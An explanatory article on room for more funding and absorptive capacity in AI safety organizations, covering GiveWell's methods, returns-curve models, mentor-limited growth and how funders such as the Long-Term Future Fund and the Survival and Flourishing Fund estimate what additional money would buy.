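# Room for more funding and absorptive capacity in AI safety organizations

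## What room for more funding means

Room for more funding is the amount of extra money an organization can spend before the next dollar would do too little good for a funder to be willing to give it. The idea comes from charity evaluation, where donors who had found a good organization wanted to know whether it needed their money. Grantmakers, who find, investigate and recommend grants for a funder, now ask the same question about AI safety organizations, which try to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence.

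Suppose a research group spends $4 million a year and does excellent work, and a donor has another $1 million to give. The group's record shows how well it used $4 million, but the donor needs to know what it would do with a fifth million. The extra money might pay for several researchers as good as the current ones. It might also sit in a bank account because the only person able to supervise newcomers has no time left, or go to a side project that nobody would have funded on its own. The donor's decision therefore depends on the marginal value of money, which is the good that the next dollar does, rather than the average good per dollar. A graph of marginal value against the organization's budget is called its returns curve. The curve usually slopes downward because an organization that chooses sensibly does its best projects first.

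Suppose the group could spend $7 million a year on work that meets the funder's standard. Its present budget is $4 million, so it has room for $3 million more. Its funding gap is the amount it could spend at that standard minus the money it expects to have. If it expects another $1 million from someone else, the gap is $2 million. Writers often treat "room for more funding" and "funding gap" as synonyms, which makes it easy to forget to subtract other donors' gifts. Absorptive capacity is how much extra money the organization can turn into useful work, and how fast, given its people, management and equipment. The same group might be able to use only $1 million of the extra money in the first year, but the full $3 million within two years.

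### Spending more and achieving more

An organization can nearly always spend more money, but the extra money may not do any good. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, almost never came across a charity whose representatives said it had enough. In GiveWell's *An essential question that no one is asking charities* (2009), Karnofsky argued that a charity could run a low-cost programme with a strong record and still be a poor place to give, because further donations might pay for something else.

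One of his examples was Smile Train, which pays doctors to repair cleft lips and palates. GiveWell's analysis suggested that it was short of surgeons rather than money, and that over half of its funds went to other things, including research and grants to other organizations. Similarly, the Aravind Eye Care System's revenue from paying patients covered its free sight-restoring surgery, so donations went to spectacles and free food. Animal Charity Evaluators (2022), which rates animal charities, looks for groups able to "absorb and effectively utilize" new donations. Smile Train could absorb them, but its surgical work did not show whether its other activities used them effectively.

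Restricting a gift to the favoured programme does not solve this. If a charity had planned to spend $1 million of its general funds on a programme and then receives $200,000 for that programme alone, it can move $200,000 of the general funds elsewhere and run the same programme as planned. A similar substitution, called funging, happens between donors when one donor's gift leads another to give less to the same organization.

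A great need does not always mean there is room for more funding. After the Japanese earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, GiveWell concluded that the relief effort had no room for more funding because the Japanese government could already pay for the best possible response. GiveWell could not reach a clear answer on the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, where needs were dire but many of the worst obstacles were logistical and did not depend on money.

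Karnofsky thought large foundations could arguably escape the problem, since they give enough at once to dictate which projects go ahead. That helps when a charity would otherwise prefer the wrong project, but much less when there is a shortage of surgeons or, in AI safety, of experienced researchers.

### The bar

An organization has no room for more funding once the returns to additional money fall steeply enough. EA Forum's *Room for more funding* points out that how steeply is a matter of definition. Funders settle it by choosing a bar, the lowest value per dollar at which they are willing to give.

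GiveWell (2021) illustrated this with three imaginary opportunities. It measured each against the cash transfers that the charity GiveDirectly makes to poor households, so "8x" means eight times as much good per dollar as those transfers. Two programmes to distribute malaria medication, one in Chad and one in Burkina Faso, could each use $5 million at 8x. A cash programme in Nigeria could use $20 million at 1x. The same three programmes have total room of $10 million if the bar is 8x, $30 million if it is 1x, and none if it is above 8x. Funding all three would do as much good as $100 million in cash transfers, an average of about 3.3x. But the last $20 million would do good at only 1x, so a donor who looked only at the average would overrate the final dollar by a factor of more than three.

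GiveWell took more than a decade to arrive at this way of counting. In 2009 it was judging charities one at a time. At first it looked for warning signs in a charity's accounts and asked what a large increase in funding would allow, but in *Some simple ways to check "room for more funding"* (2009) it described the replies as "not very helpful". Late that year it began asking how a charity's activities would change at different levels of funding. It found that the health charity VillageReach had room for several million dollars over six years; by early 2011 VillageReach had met its short-term need and had room for about $1.4 million more. A later method, described in GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding*, took the total each top charity said it could use productively in three years and subtracted what it had or would probably receive. GiveWell had not yet set a numerical threshold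 for "productively".

By November 2021, room for more funding had come to mean the total amount that could go to all the opportunities GiveWell had found above a stated bar, then usually 8x. By this measure, GiveWell forecast that it would have $560 million available that year but find only $450 million of opportunities, even after setting aside up to $100 million for grants between 5x and 8x. It held the remaining $110 million over to 2022. *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* (Beasley, 2021) reported that some groups worried this sent donors the wrong message. GiveWell defended the decision by saying that good opportunities existed but it lacked the researchers to find them.

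That defence has some merit. The room for more funding that GiveWell identified rose from about $200 million in 2020 to the forecast $450 million a year later, although the world's need for malaria nets had not doubled. GiveWell had hired researchers and begun accepting programmes about as good as its top charities, whereas before it had looked for better ones. So a funder's estimate of room depends partly on how hard it has looked and what it has looked for. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) had made a similar complaint that donors in general found funding gaps because those were mostly what they had searched for.

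### What people mean by a gap

Two people who agree on the bar can still picture the returns curve differently. In *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017), Max Dalton distinguished the possibilities, starting from a graph of an organization's total impact against its funding. The slope at any budget is the marginal value of funding at that point. Nobody can observe the true graph, so any claim about a funding gap is a claim about a model of it.

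On the strict model, money beyond a budget X\* achieves nothing, so an organization that has received X so far has a gap of X\* − X. Dalton suspected that no one really believes this. In what he called a relative gap, X\* is the budget at which the organization's impact per extra dollar falls to the level available elsewhere, and a donor should fund the organization up to that point. If a better alternative turns up, X\* falls and the gap shrinks, even though nothing has changed inside the organization.

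A relative gap is robust when the graph bends sharply at X\*, with steep returns before it and shallow returns after, because many different alternatives then lead to the same X\*. GiveWell's three imaginary programmes have this shape. Their room for more funding is $10 million at a bar of 8x, 5x or 2x, and rises to $30 million only when the bar drops to 1x. A grantmaker facing such a curve can be quite unsure about the bar and still grant the right amount, whereas on a smooth curve every change in the bar changes that amount.

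*Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (Dalton and Owen Cotton-Barratt, Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017) argues that returns usually diminish smoothly because opportunities tend to range from better to worse without big jumps. Uncertainty smooths the curve further. If a charity can use no money past some limit, a donor might think that limit equally likely to lie anywhere between $2 million and $4 million. At $3 million the next dollar has an even chance of being useful, so its expected value is half of what it was at $2 million. The donor's best estimate of returns therefore declines gradually, even though the true returns drop abruptly at the limit.

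An organization that cannot put more money into its main work this year can use it to hire people who will let that work grow later, or add it to reserves. Larger reserves lengthen the organization's runway, the time it could keep operating on those reserves at its present spending. Senior staff can then spend less time raising money, and next year's donors can give elsewhere. This last benefit assumes those donors can find something nearly as good to fund in the rest of the field.

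Dalton and Cotton-Barratt still saw a use for funding gaps, because they help donors coordinate. If one charity has a gap of $5 million and another a gap of $2 million, donors can simply split their money five to two. A reader commenting on *Returns functions and funding gaps*, the EA Forum version of Dalton's essay, objected that an evaluator who knows a charity's budget closely may be able to see where returns drop. A more radical objection comes from Michael Dickens, whom the EA Forum cites as finding no detectable diminishing returns in work on existential risk. If he is right, the size of a budget is a poor guide to how much room remains. That depends on how quickly returns fall as the budget grows, which a grantmaker has to estimate.

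### Who asks for money and who gives it

Research groups in AI safety, such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, study how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to limit the damage when they do not. Evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Training programmes such as MATS run fellowships of several months in which experienced researchers mentor newcomers. Some organizations also employ research managers, who plan, support and supervise researchers' work but do not necessarily lead the research. Policy and advocacy groups include GovAI, which studies how to govern AI, and ControlAI, which campaigns. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (September 2025) estimated that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, including 31 people at METR,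 19 at Apollo and ten at Redwood. One reader objected that the count misses many people in universities who do such work without calling it AI safety. In organizations as small as these three, a single manager's lack of time can limit how much funding is useful.

Most of the money comes from a few sources. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November 2026, lists Coefficient Giving as by far the largest. This foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly spends the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It gave about $409 million in 2025 and is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks part-time evaluators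 to recommend grants for its funders, and its total rose from $35 million in 2025 to $64 million in 2026. Other sources include pooled funds, which combine money from many donors, and small grantmaking platforms such as Manifund, which expects to give $8 million in 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because it passes from one funder to another. An organization may also draw on several funders at once. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. None of these three could work out FAR.AI's funding gap without guessing what the other two would give.

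Neglectedness is how few resources a cause receives relative to its size. It describes the field rather than any one organization in it, though donors often take it as a sign that extra money goes far.

### The Singularity Institute in 2011

GiveWell put its question to an AI safety group as early as February 2011, when Karnofsky questioned Jasen Murray and others at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Institute worked on the theory of "friendly AI", a future AI that would reliably benefit people. Karnofsky had mentioned in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that readers had asked several times what a donation to the Institute was worth.

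According to rough figures in Karnofsky (2011), the Institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Asked whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more activity, the Institute replied, "At the moment, we don't have immediate plans for more funding." Possible uses included better living and working space for the staff and a proposed panel of experts to make sense of confusing scientific literatures, though the panel might not be part of the Institute. A project to build friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year, but only once the groundwork and the team were in place. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Institute, gave much the same picture that May in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). He said the Institute seemed to have enough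 money for what it was doing and should be thinking about how to scale up its search for answers.

A detailed spending plan would not have been enough for Karnofsky, because he doubted that the Institute had the right team or approach, though he accepted many of its premises, including that AI could threaten human survival. Some of its supporters had told him these doubts did not matter, because the stakes were so high that even a minute chance of success made the project worthwhile. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had reasoned this way. He rejected the argument, and the Institute's staff said they did too. The argument applies equally to the first dollar and the hundred-millionth, so a donor cannot use it to decide when to stop giving.

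The conversation is weak evidence about the Institute's capacity. Murray ran its visiting fellows programme, not its finances, and although the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, corrected the notes, staff later complained that Murray had not represented the organization well. The reaction on the forum LessWrong is more informative. Under *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, one reader was disappointed to find no definite plan for more money. Another replied that such a group cannot scale up the way a health programme can, and needs enough money to "snap up the right people as they come along". A third commenter found this plausible, but wanted the Institute to show that such people existed and that only a lack of funds kept it from hiring them. This kind of room for more funding is real, but it depends on good candidates appearing, and a grantmaker has to judge how likely that is.

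The argument resumed a year later in the comments on Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique from 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, wrote that recent improvements in how it was run could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director, disagreed and listed changes that had cost very little. Yudkowsky replied that he had been unable to run the organization himself, that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either, and that donations had kept it going long enough to find and hire Muehlhauser. On that account, management was the Institute's binding constraint, the scarce input that stops an organization from growing even when it has money, but donations still helped by paying for the years it took to find a manager.

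## Estimating how quickly returns fall as a budget grows

The Singularity Institute's supporters argued about whether more money would help it. A grantmaker also has to estimate the size of the benefit and the budget at which it would become too small to justify more funding. One way is to sketch the organization's returns curve, even if most of the numbers are guesses.

Let *x* be the organization's yearly budget and *v*(*x*) the marginal value of money at that budget. The unit can be anything that allows a comparison with other uses of the money, such as GiveWell's multiples of a cash transfer. Let *B* be the budget the organization has already secured and λ the funder's bar. As the budget rises, *v*(*x*) falls, until at some budget *x*\* the next dollar does exactly as much good as the bar requires:

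*v*(*x*\*) = λ

Room for more funding is then *x*\* − *B*.

### A worked example

Suppose a research group has secured $4 million for the year. (The numbers are invented.) Marginal value is 3 per dollar up to a budget of $5 million. It then falls in a straight line to 1 at $7 million, and more gently to 0.2 at $9 million. If the bar is 1, *x*\* is $7 million and the group has room for $3 million more. If the bar is 2, *x*\* is $6 million and it has room for $2 million more.

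Suppose a donor gives the group $5 million, which brings its budget to $9 million. The first $1 million of the gift produces 3 million units of value, the next $2 million produces 4 million units, and the last $2 million produces 1.2 million units. The total is 8.2 million units, or an average of 1.64 per dollar. That average is above the bar of 1, but the last dollar yields only 0.2. The last $2 million would have produced at least 2 million units in any project that met the bar, so the donor should have given the group $3 million and the rest to such a project.

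A grantmaker who sets the bar slightly wrong does little harm in this example. With a bar of 0.8 instead of 1, the room for more funding grows by $500,000, because the curve is shallow beyond $7 million. With a bar of 1.2, it shrinks by $200,000, because the curve is steeper before that point. Either way, each misplaced dollar produces nearly as much value as the bar requires. Missing the decline altogether does much more harm. A grantmaker who assumed that the group's present value of 3 per dollar would continue to $9 million would expect 15 million units from the $5 million gift, almost twice what it would produce.

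Marginal value sometimes rises before it falls. A small group might spend its next $200,000 on a manager who helps everyone else get more done, which would make later dollars more valuable. Marginal value can then equal the bar at two budgets. The larger budget is the candidate for *x*\*, but the grantmaker also has to check that the gift's average value per dollar exceeds the bar, because the early dollars may fall below it.

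### Why newcomers take time from the people who produce most

In research groups, returns can fall much faster than they would just from funding the best projects first, because newcomers need help from experienced colleagues who would otherwise be doing the most valuable work.

The economist Edith Penrose gave the classic account of this problem in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Mahoney (2009) summarizes her argument in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*. Managers who have worked together know things about the firm and each other that no outsider knows, so a firm cannot hire people who already have this experience. It needs its existing managers "even to greet, let alone to install and instruct, the new personnel", which limits how many managers it can add. If it expands faster than the newcomers can gain experience with their colleagues,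 it becomes less efficient.

Penrose's limit restricts how fast a firm can grow but not its eventual size. Once new staff have settled in, their managers have more time, and the firm has more managers for the next expansion. A returns curve for a single year therefore drops steeply at the limit, but in later years the drop comes at a larger budget.

Studies of firms broadly support her. *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) examined well over 100,000 Dutch firms in the 2010s, repeating an earlier study of 11,525 Swedish firms. In both countries, firms that had recently grown by hiring went on to hire more slowly. A shortage of managers would explain this, but so would a shortage of good opportunities, since a firm that has just grown quickly may have taken the easiest ones. The Dutch study measured how many people firms employed,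 not the value of their work. It also excluded surviving firms that had fewer than 20 employees in the final year, and both Apollo and Redwood were below that size in the 2025 count of the field.

Software managers met a similar problem on a shorter timescale. Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) divides the burden of adding people to a project into training and communication. Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work. Everyone also has more colleagues to keep in touch with. If everyone had to coordinate with everyone else, doubling a team from ten people to twenty would roughly quadruple the number of pairs, from 45 to 190.

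In a magazine article drawn from the same material, Brooks complained that managers treat people and months as interchangeable and respond to a delay by adding staff, which makes the delay much worse. The essay *Adding Manpower* quotes the law he drew from this, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, and his admission that the law oversimplifies outrageously. Some work cannot go faster however many people join it. Brooks's example was debugging, where one step often has to follow another, as it does in a line of research where each experiment depends on the last.

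Brooks was mostly concerned with projects that had a deadline, but a research group with several years ahead of it has time to make up the output lost to training. Suppose, again with invented figures, that supervising a newcomer reduces a mentor's output by a fifth for one year. The newcomer produces a tenth of what a mentor does in that year, and half in the second year, without supervision. Compared with not hiring, the group is behind by 0.1 of a mentor's yearly output after one year and ahead by 0.4 after two. The marginal value of money spent on hiring this newcomer is therefore negative when measured over one year and positive over two.

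### How fast the number of mentors can grow

A simple model shows how quickly a group can escape a shortage of mentors by training more of them. Let *M*(*t*) be the number of mentors in year *t*. Each mentor takes *k* newcomers a year. A share *p* of each year's newcomers become mentors themselves, τ years after their first year ends. The mentors who join next year were therefore newcomers τ years ago:

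*M*(*t* + 1) = *M*(*t*) + *pk* × *M*(*t* − τ)

If the number of mentors grows at a steady yearly rate *g*, the group adds *g* × *M*(*t*) mentors next year. It also has (1 + *g*)^τ times as many mentors now as it had τ years ago. Putting both into the equation gives

*g*(1 + *g*)^τ = *pk*

If each mentor takes one newcomer a year and 40% of newcomers become mentors after three years, the number of mentors grows by about 22% a year and doubles in roughly three and a half years. If each mentor takes two newcomers a year instead, growth rises only to about 34%.

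Doubling the intake raises annual growth only from 22% to 34%, because next year's new mentors come from the smaller group of mentors that existed three years ago. At 22% growth, that group was 55% as large as today's. It produces new mentors equal to 40% of its own size, which is 22% of today's group. Doubling the intake raises the 40% to 80%, but at 34% growth the earlier group was only 42% as large as today's, and 80% of 42% is about 34%.

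If a share *d* of mentors leave each year, the equation becomes (*g* + *d*)(1 + *g*)^τ = *pk*. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Growth in mentors per year |
|---|---|
| One newcomer per mentor, 40% become mentors, three-year lag, nobody leaves | 22% |
| Two newcomers per mentor | 34% |
| One-year lag | 31% |
| 20% become mentors | 14% |
| 10% of mentors leave each year | 16% |
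| 20% of mentors leave each year | 10% |

A group that loses a fifth of its mentors each year grows less than half as fast as one that keeps them all. That rate of loss is realistic for some kinds of work. In the *Notes and References* to his book, Brooks cites the computer scientist Fernando Corbató's advice that a long project should expect 20% of its staff to leave each year. He also cites an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can sustain staff growth of 30% a year, and that faster growth harms the informal ties between people. Vyssotsky's estimate is close to some of the figures in the table, but it is one person's judgement about large software projects and does not confirm assumptions about AI safety.

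The gain from a larger intake is also less certain than it looks in the table. A mentor with two newcomers has less time for each, so a smaller share may become mentors. If that share fell from 40% to 20%, *pk* would not change and growth would stay at 22%, so the group would pay for twice as many newcomers without getting any more mentors.

### What a group can absorb in one year and in five

Suppose a group has five mentors, each of whom can take one newcomer this year, and each newcomer costs $250,000 a year in salary, equipment and other expenses. If a donor gives the group $5 million to spend on newcomers within the year, it can use $1.25 million. The other $3.75 million would have to go to reserves, projects that need no new researchers, or newcomers whom nobody has time to direct. If the group started with the $4 million budget from the earlier example, it would run out of mentors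 at $5.25 million, close to where the curve in that example begins to fall.

The same gift looks much more useful over several years, because the mentors can take five more newcomers each year. If each newcomer needs the group's money for only one year, the $5 million pays for four years of newcomers. If they all stay on at the same cost and no longer need a mentor, the group pays five salaries in the first year, ten in the second and fifteen in the third, and the money runs out four months into the third year. A grantmaker therefore needs to know where newcomers go after their first year and who will pay those who stay.

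Growth in the number of mentors adds little to what a group can spend on newcomers in its first five years of training them. The 22% growth rate applies to a group that has already been training people steadily for some years. A group that starts with five mentors and takes its first newcomers this year will still have five in its fourth year and will have seven in its fifth, when two of the first five newcomers begin to mentor. Over the same five years, a group with people already on their way to becoming mentors would go from five mentors to about 11. If each mentor takes one new person a year, the group that is just starting could spend $6.75 million on newcomers over the five years, counting only each newcomer's first-year costs. That is $500,000 more than it could spend if it stayed at five mentors.

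Most of the additional room for funding over five years comes from having more years in which to spend, at least for a group that is new to training. When an organization says it can use $5 million, the grantmaker should ask over what period.

### Where the model fails

The most obvious way around the mentor limit is to hire experienced people. If the group with five mentors hires two researchers who can mentor newcomers immediately, it has seven mentors in the first year instead of the fifth, when training would have brought it to that number. GiveWell did something like this as its research team more than doubled between 2017 and 2021. It had mostly hired and trained junior researchers, but in the later years it hired more senior staff with previous experience. Penrose's point still applies in part, since even an excellent researcher needs time to learn how a group works. If the new hires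 come from another AI safety organization, that organization loses two mentors.

A merger can bring in a whole team that already works well together. The Swedish study found that firms that bought others went on to hire faster than they otherwise would have. In the Netherlands, Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found that acquisitions slowed hiring at first, though by less than previous hiring did, and raised it two to four years later. The initial slowdown was greater for small and young firms, which most AI safety groups resemble. The later benefits were largest when the two firms' activities were related but not the same. A merger therefore looks like a poor way to use a one-year gift, though it might raise how much a group can absorb a few years later.

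Purchased services need few or no mentors. A research group can pay outsiders to rate the outputs of a language model, buy computing time, or hire a translator. The time of the researchers who design the work and use the results can still limit this spending, but a few hours of a mentor's attention may direct much more money this way than when the money goes to a newcomer. Money can also go to people who need little supervision, such as established researchers working alone, or to tasks that split into separate parts, since Brooks's communication burden is small when people rarely have to coordinate.

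A group can also hire graduates of a fellowship such as MATS, who have completed part of their training elsewhere. If this cuts the lag from three years to two, growth in the model rises from 22% to about 25%. But fellowships need mentors too, so this may only move the shortage from the group to the fellowships.

### How funders draw the curve

Funders rarely have enough information to build a model like this for every applicant. A simpler method is to rank projects and add up their costs. In August 2023 Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh of the Long-Term Future Fund published the result of such an exercise on the EA Forum. The fund's grants averaged about $35,000 and were meant to reduce global catastrophic risks, and many of the grants were in AI safety.

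One grantmaker investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other fund managers could add scores. The fund approved applications whose average score passed a threshold. Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and added up their costs from the top down, so he could see how much money the fund would need at any threshold. This is a returns curve, with the score in place of marginal value. Zhang and Parikh picked applications at random from each part of the ranking, and Zhang blended them into fictional examples of what donors would be paying for.

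| Budget for six months | Score needed | An example of what the money would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Well above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science graduate to look for new ways in which advanced models fail |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a researcher with a doctorate to develop a new approach to understanding how language models work inside |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts about AI into Spanish |
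| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a researcher whose earlier training grant had produced no substantial results to change fields |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the fund managers did not think particularly impactful |

Each row includes everything in the rows above it. With $1.2 million, the fund would have paid for the first two groups of projects and $200,000 worth of the third. Its threshold at the time was 2.9, so the fund was between the second and third rows.

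The curve had also moved as the fund received more and better applications. Before November 2022 the threshold was 2.0, but the fund had never spent as much as $7.5 million in six months because too few applications met it. By August 2023, funding every application that met the same threshold would have taken that much. Zhang and Parikh assumed that application quality would stay the same if the fund raised more than it expected. They called this conservative because a fund with more money could seek out better projects.

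The ranking is a more reliable guide to what the next dollar would buy than to the value of the whole budget. Fund managers mostly wanted to know whether an application would pass the threshold, so they took less care in scoring applications that were clearly above or below it. They also did not explicitly try to measure value per dollar. A project that scored 3 was not necessarily one and a half times as good as one that scored 2, so nobody could use the scores to calculate an average like the 1.64 in the earlier example. The Long-Term Future Fund later described the most promising applications it had turned down for lack of money. A third post, *The Grant Decision Boundary*, covered applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected. A donor deciding on the next grant mainly needs to know about applications near the threshold.

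These budgets and thresholds no longer apply. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that they were stepping back and spending what was left. Few others were making grants in AI safety when the fund started in 2017, but by 2026 several funders had large programmes for the same sorts of projects. About a quarter of the remaining money will go to EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund, which is meant to build the field's absorptive capacity through fast grants to early-stage projects. Up to three-quarters will go mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several funders share evaluators. Lightcone Commons expects to give $15 million to $25 million in that round.

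Lightcone Commons uses a version of the S-process, which Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* explains that the S stands for simulation. Evaluators, called recommenders, draw the returns curves directly. In the 2025 round, twelve recommenders each wrote a marginal utility function for each application, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). This function is the *v*(*x*) of the earlier example, with the size of the grant as *x*. The recommenders discussed the applications and adjusted their functions during the round. Tallinn, who provided the money, wrote similar functions for how far he wanted to defer to each recommender. The software used all of these functions to simulate different ways of dividing the decisions, and Tallinn could make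 final adjustments to the grants.

In an earlier version of the software, recommenders described each curve with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bent between the two. The software then let the recommenders take turns, each time giving $1,000 to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender valued most.

The curve was a straight line by default, which gives applicants a reason to ask for a lot. Suppose the first dollar is worth 3, the bar is 1, and marginal value falls in a straight line to zero at some amount *X*. The right grant is then two-thirds of *X*. An applicant gets $400,000 if the recommender believes it could use at most $600,000. If the applicant persuades the recommender that it could find some use for $1.2 million, it gets $800,000, even though its best projects are no better or larger than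 before. The recommender could avoid this by drawing a curve that stays high while the good projects last and then drops. But that requires knowing how much money the good projects can use, and an applicant's statement of how much it could spend may not help much with that.

Recommenders can also disagree widely about the same organization. In 2025 they worked in a main track of six people and two specialized tracks of three people each, one focused on fairness and one on freedom. A simulated recommender averaged everyone's functions. MIRI received a recommendation of $1,561,000 from the freedom track, $46,000 from the main track, and nothing from the simulated recommender. FAR.AI's recommendations totaled $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the simulated recommender and no more than $170,000 from any one track. This suggests that MIRI had a few strong supporters, while many recommenders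 thought moderately well of FAR.AI. The amounts are an imperfect measure of opinion, because money from one track may reduce the value that the others see in giving more.

The round recommended a total of $34.33 million, compared with an advance estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the S-process and the same three tracks for its main round in 2026. Evaluators for Lightcone Commons rank projects by priority. This takes less work than drawing a curve for every applicant, but a ranking does not show how much better the first project is than the tenth, or how quickly either one's returns would fall if its grant were larger.

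## Checking whether mentors, managers or hiring set the limit

A research group's returns can fall steeply as it grows if it runs short of mentors, but it may run out of managers, operations staff, suitable candidates or money first. A grantmaker who knows which of these is scarce can judge when returns will fall, and whether a grant could let the group grow further before they do.

### Asking what one addition would change

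One way to find an organization's binding constraint is to ask its leaders how much more it would achieve over the next year if it got each of these for free next month: an experienced mentor, a research manager, a head of operations, a good junior researcher, or a year's senior salary in cash. If a mentor would add a lot but a junior researcher would add little because nobody has time to direct the work, mentors are the binding constraint. If the cash would add as much as any of the people because the leaders already know whom they would hire with it, the organization is short of money.

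It helps to ask the question again, supposing the group already has what it first wished for. A group that gains a mentor may still have nobody with time to recruit the junior researchers the mentor could supervise. In that case, a grant for five junior researchers will go unspent until the group has both a mentor and someone to run hiring.

Leaders can give the wrong answer about what limits their organization. Applicants for funding have a reason to say that money is the limit, and founders who are used to supervising everyone may not think of their own time as scarce. A grantmaker can check their answers against recent events in the organization.

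| Possible shortage | Signs of it | What else might explain them |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors | The group refuses applicants it rates highly because nobody can supervise them | The applicants were weaker than the group now remembers |
| Research managers | Founders supervise everyone, and projects wait weeks for their comments | The founders do not want to delegate |
| Operations staff | Researchers spend their days on contracts and recruitment; a senior operations post stays open for months | The job description puts off suitable people |
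| Junior researchers | Mentors have time to spare and find few applicants they want | The bar is too high, or few people saw the advertisement |
| Money | The group has named candidates it would hire tomorrow and no funds to pay them | Another funder is about to pay |

A fellowship with empty places fits more than one row, since it may have too few mentors or too few applicants the mentors want. The most useful evidence is often a specific case, such as the last good candidate the group turned away and the reason. A group that lacks supervisors should be able to describe several such people.

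### How fast a research group can take people in

In an online question session with the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), a reader asked why all but one of the fund's latest grants had gone to individuals. Adam Gleave, an AI researcher on the fund's team, replied that most organizations, at least in AI safety, could grow by only 10–30% a year while still giving people adequate mentorship. He thought more applicants would help these organizations choose better people but would not necessarily lead them to hire more. He saw grants to individuals partly as a way for talented people to keep developing while organizations grew.

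Under Gleave's range, a group of ten would hire one to three people in the first year. After five years it would have about 16 people at the lower rate and 37 at the higher one, so a grantmaker who accepts the range still has to work out where a particular group falls within it.

Gleave's reason was that people learn research by apprenticeship. The only methods he had seen work were doctorates, residencies and working in a team with more experienced researchers. Assistants and advice from peers could free some of senior researchers' time, but he doubted that such measures would more than double the growth rate.

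Another participant replied that some organizations could grow much faster and might eventually take most of the funding. Work that relied on engineering or marketing would be easier to expand than research. One example was an organization to manage data on biological risks, which might use $10 million to $100 million a year. The participant also thought funding itself had kept groups small. With only one large funder, founders had little assurance that anyone would fund a big organization later, so it was safer to design one that worked well at a small size.

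Gleave agreed that growth rates vary a lot between fields. He pointed out that technology start-ups can expand quickly because they don't have to teach new employees to program. So the disagreement is largely about what a newcomer has to learn on the job. An evaluator that needs software engineers to build and maintain its testing tools can hire people who already have most of the skill. But a team looking for a new way to study deception in AI models has to teach judgement about which experiments are worth running, and few people outside the field have it.

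The 10–30% range is a personal impression without data behind it. It is similar to the results of the growth formula in the previous section, but that formula also assumes that newcomers need mentors. One reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's session doubted this assumption because the founders of the existing AI safety groups had no AI safety mentors. Their example shows that some people can manage without a mentor, but it gives little evidence of how many tried and failed. A donor would need to know that before paying for a hundred newcomers to work alone.

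### More newcomers than places

Gleave also guessed that, if organizations kept growing at this rate, they would outpace the supply of talented people within three to seven years, or between late 2023 and late 2027. In 2026 there was little sign of such a shortage among junior researchers. A late April 2026 review of about three years' writing on hiring in AI safety projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year. The September 2025 count of the whole field came to about 1,100 full-time equivalents, so growth of 10–30% would add 110 to 330 posts a year. Departures and new organizations create further openings, and some people complete more than one fellowship, but the number of people finishing fellowships is still much larger than the number of openings.

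MATS nevertheless reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. MATS is unusually prestigious, so other programmes may do worse. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of several programmes, but it includes only those who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn and relies on quick, subjective judgements about who worked in AI safety. If 80% of this year's fellows found such work, they would number 1,600 to 2,000, more than the entire field in the 2025 count. Either the share who find jobs will fall, or these figures understate the field's size or growth.

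The imbalance matters for donors who pay to bring people into the field. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which gave more than $150 million in 2025, argues that such work multiplies the impact of the person doing it. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety roughly doubles their own contribution. But if the friend takes one of a fixed number of supervised places, another applicant loses it, and the gain is only the difference between what the two would contribute. The argument is much stronger when the recruit can supervise others or needs no supervision.

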